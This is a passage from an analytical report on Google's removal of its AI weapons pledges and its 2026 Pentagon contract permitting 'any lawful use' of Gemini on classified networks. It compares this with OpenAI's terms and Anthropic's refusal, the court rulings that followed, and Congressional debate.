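Google withdrew from bidding on JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because of the pledges, though that was in 2018, soon after the employee protest. Its decision to leave Maven is weaker evidence that the pledges constrained it, because Google made that decision under pressure from employees, before the pledges existed.

The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes a complaint that a former Google employee filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024, someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google for help making Gemini identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. According to internal documents attached to the complaint, support staff offered suggestions and ran tests. The name on the request matched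 an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complaint describes as a military contractor.

Google denied a breach, saying that it had answered a general question as it would for any customer, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, too little for "any meaningful usage". The Post noted that Google's video service charges 15 cents a minute for object tracking after the first 1,000 minutes. At that rate, $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage, although the request concerned Gemini, whose price may differ. The weapons and surveillance pledges had no exception for small customers. Google had listed scale as a factor to weigh for technologies with several uses, but separately from the list of things it would refuse.

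The complaint is still an allegation, and it concerns a help-desk exchange rather than a signed contract. But it suggests that a pledge can work when executives review a $10 billion bid and still fail when a customer with an ordinary account asks for technical support. GenAI.mil would have gone through executive review, so Google would probably have checked it against the pledges and, given how it had judged Workspace and JWCC, probably approved it.

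### Permission and signal

Removing the pledges therefore made little difference to whether Google could undertake the deployment it described in December 2025. The removal mattered more for uses that were borderline under the old pledges, such as imagery analysis and agents that help choose targets, because Google no longer has to reconcile them with a pledge.

Human Rights Watch claimed instead that the change signalled a willingness to do military work. This is more plausible, because a company can send such a signal even if its old rules already allowed the work. The timing of Google's $200 million contract, which it won in July 2025, five months after the change, is weak evidence for the claim. Walker and Kurian had been telling the Pentagon for years that Google wanted its business, and Kelly presented the contract as building on earlier work with the Navy, the Air Force and the Defense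 Innovation Unit. Anthropic, which later insisted on limits of its own, received a parallel award.

Human Rights Watch noted that Google employees had at least been able to cite the old principles when they objected to a project, as those who asked about JWCC in 2021 had done. Employees who object to a weapons contract can no longer cite a pledge against it and now have to argue that its risks are too high.

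In 2026, the Pentagon refused Anthropic's terms, rejecting limits on some of the same subjects as Google's 2018 pledges. If Google had still publicly promised not to build weapons, it might have faced the same demand to give way, especially once it began negotiating over classified work.

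## The April 2026 agreement and the standard of lawful use

Google signed an amendment to its Pentagon contract on 27 April 2026, ending its negotiations over classified work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) identified the contract as the one from July 2025 worth up to $200 million, and reported that the department was already using Gemini on GenAI.mil under it.

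### What changed on classified networks

Gemini could already run on classified systems before the amendment, which set the terms on which the Pentagon could use it. In May 2025 Google Cloud announced an authorisation for Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and said customers could use Gemini at the secret and top-secret levels, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

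The only limit in Google's December release no longer applied to this work. On a classified network, a planner can enter the time and place of a real strike, add secret satellite images and ask Gemini to compare targets. The Jerusalem Post noted that such networks are used for mission planning and weapons targeting.

Google told Bloomberg that the deal included access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. An official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no such connection in September. With API access, the department or its contractors could build Gemini into a planning system that Google didn't design and may never see.

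The detailed terms all come from press reports, mainly one by the technology news site The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter. Google confirmed the contract but not its details, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. A Pentagon official did confirm the "lawful use" wording to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

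### Sorting the reported terms

Contractual limits on use vary in strength. A binding prohibition gives the supplier a remedy, such as suspending the service, if the customer goes ahead with a forbidden use. A statement of intent records what the parties expect or think proper but doesn't bind them. A right of refusal lets the supplier turn down a particular use even when the contract doesn't forbid it.

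| Reported term | Kind of clause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system for "any lawful government purpose" | Permission | Excludes only unlawful uses |
| Without "appropriate human oversight and control", the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection | Statement of intent, on most readings | Records a shared view |
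| Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" | Denial of a right of refusal | Google can't block a lawful operation |
| Google helps adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request | Duty on the supplier | The Pentagon can have technical obstacles removed |

The term on surveillance and weapons is the hardest to classify. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) described the deal as having no exceptions for either subject, while eWeek quoted a sentence that covers both. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the sentence has no legal force, and experts told Fortune that it puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). A drafter who wanted a ban would normally write "may not" or "shall not". The sentence begins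 with "the parties agree", so Google could cite it in a dispute, but the reported terms don't cover what would happen next.

Even if the sentence were a binding ban, its scope would be unclear. The phrase about oversight comes after both surveillance and weapons and may qualify both. If so, the parties have no objection to mass surveillance that humans properly supervise. "Appropriate" also has no reported definition. A Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the contract may require little more than the department's own policy, which the department can rewrite.

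The duty to adjust safety settings matters because developers train and filter their models to decline some requests, which can limit a customer even if the contract doesn't. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Fortune that Google would have to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something it wanted to do. On his reading, the government can do whatever it wants within the law.

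It is unclear whether the new terms govern unclassified use on GenAI.mil. The amendment changed a contract that reportedly covered the platform. In January 2026 Hegseth had told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of a later court opinion. That suggests the Pentagon would want the same standard on classified and unclassified networks. But press accounts tie the new terms to classified work, and an amendment can add terms for one use without changing the rest of the contract.

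The contract papers released so far don't settle the matter. The Intercept sued for them and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the July 2025 deals and later amendments. By September, the government had not yet produced Google's documents on classified networks (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

### The comparison with OpenAI's contract

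Bullock thought Google's terms were more permissive than OpenAI's. He found no guarantee in Google's contract that the department would not use the company's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, while OpenAI's contract seemed to him to include one. OpenAI's contract also appeared to lack the language about removing safeguards. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

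That evidence is incomplete. Bullock cautioned that only a small part of OpenAI's contract was public and that other clauses could undermine the company's assurances. In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document that called for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon redacted all the text under the same heading in the February agreement on classified networks.

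If OpenAI kept that phrase out and kept control of its safeguards, it has a real protection that Google gave up. But the two companies may have agreed to much the same thing in different words if the redacted text requires models that rarely refuse. In The Intercept's view, OpenAI's deal also allows any use the government considers legal.

### Who should decide

The Washington Examiner reported that Pentagon officials say they don't want to conduct mass domestic surveillance or field fully autonomous weapons, but they refuse to give private companies the final say over how the department uses their products. The argument for this position is partly about democratic accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress makes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts and military lawyers apply them, but nobody elects Google's executives. If every supplier added its own bans,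 what an officer could do would depend on which company's model the officer was using.

Some critics of military AI accept part of this. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that she worried about private corporations making decisions in warfare that should be a state's responsibility, including decisions about guardrails.

The argument is strong against a supplier that could shut down a system during an operation, but weaker against a limit both sides accept in advance, because a government that dislikes one company's terms can buy from another.

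It also assumes that the law restricts the uses in question. Legal experts told Fortune that current law allows agencies to buy Americans' data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which amounts to mass surveillance. Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth in July that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. If they are right, a standard of lawful use excludes very little in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two areas that worry people most.

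Democratic control also requires legislators to know what the Pentagon has agreed to. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and seven other companies covering classified networks. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that it had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text and an explanation of any differences between the eight contracts. She also urged Google and six of the other companies to publish theirs (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026).

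Google made a narrower case. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" supporting national security, and listed areas of work including logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. Google considered it responsible to provide its commercial models through an API on industry-standard terms. It also said it still shared a consensus against using AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight".

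As in December, Google gave examples of benign uses, and they don't limit what the Pentagon may do. The point about industry standards is better, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. A refusal by Google would probably have affected the Pentagon's choice of supplier more than its actions. Nolan reported that Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military and plans to continue. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, told her that the company's internal memo on military partnerships didn't explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

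Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He objected that Google "can't veto usage", had promised to change its safety filters on request, and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His description closely matches the reported terms, though "no legal restrictions" is true only of the contract, since the Pentagon must still follow the law.

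Employees had sent Pichai an open letter on the day of the signing, asking him to refuse. Counts that week ranged from more than 560 to more than 600 signatures, and the DeepMind researcher put the total at around 1,000 by 4 May. The signatories wrote that the only way to keep Google clear of such harms was "to reject any classified workloads", because otherwise those uses might occur without their knowing or being able to stop them.

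Their objection would still apply if the agreement were better drafted, because Google can't enforce any prohibition, however strict, if it can't detect breaches. But refusing all classified work would also rule out translation and fleet maintenance, and it wouldn't prevent unclassified military uses such as counting vehicles in commercial satellite images.

### The drone-swarm withdrawal

On 11 February, while the pressure for lawful-use terms was building, Google told the government that it was pulling out of a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge. The challenge sought technology to turn spoken commands into digital instructions for a group of autonomous drones. Google cited a lack of resources. Internal records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

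The order of events doesn't prove that ethics decided the matter, and both explanations could be true. If the review did decide it, Google can still turn down military work a year after dropping its pledges. The Next Web inferred that Google distinguishes between building a specific weapon and selling access to a general model, and doubted that the distinction means much on a classified network.

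The 2018 pledge against weapons and technology whose main purpose is injury would probably have covered a voice interface for drones that attack people, because the interface would relay orders to the weapon. The pledge probably wouldn't have applied if the drones only carried cameras.

The same pledge is harder to apply to Gemini on a classified network. The model also translates cables and schedules repairs, so injury is not its principal purpose, and the pledge would not clearly have barred the deal. But Google also promised in 2018 to limit harmful uses of its general technologies, and that promise is hard to reconcile with a contract under which Google gives up any veto and loosens its filters on request.

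The distinction between a weapon and a general model can also fail in practice. With API access, another contractor could use Gemini to interpret spoken orders for a drone swarm, and Google would then have supplied a major part of a system that it had declined to build. The DeepMind researcher told Fortune that current language models are too slow and too large to run on a drone, but an interpreter could run on a server at the operator's end. A human giving orders by voice might count as "appropriate human oversight".

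Biddle reported that in the July 2025 contracts, Google and the other three companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for purposes that included warfighting and intelligence. That is closer to bespoke development than to the sale of an ordinary business product.

### Anthropic's refusal and the courts

Anthropic's contracts banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon said a supplier's restrictions could cause military operations to fail, and in March it designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

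The courts have split on the two designations of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought on 20 November that the court probably would.

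As long as the September ruling stands, a company that insists on its own limits risks being excluded from Pentagon systems as well as losing a contract. Google signed before that ruling but after the designations, so it knew the possible consequences of refusing.

### Google and Congress since the agreement

Google has kept the agreement despite resignations. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director left in June over the Pentagon contracts. Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not sufficient for deploying AI safely in military and classified settings. According to EconoTimes, Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI Principles. Google can decline a contract after such a review, but under the reported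 terms it can't block a lawful use after signing.

Congress could set its own limits through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. In April, Axios reported that legislators were far from agreeing on safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted a "five-second rule" to give the person approving an AI weapon's action time to think.

A Senate panel had approved some provisions by the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill for 2027 (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026), but the two chambers had not agreed on a final text.

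Google's contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini only for lawful purposes, so a new statute would change the permitted uses without renegotiation. If Congress loosened the law, the Pentagon could do more with Gemini, and Google would have no contractual right to object.
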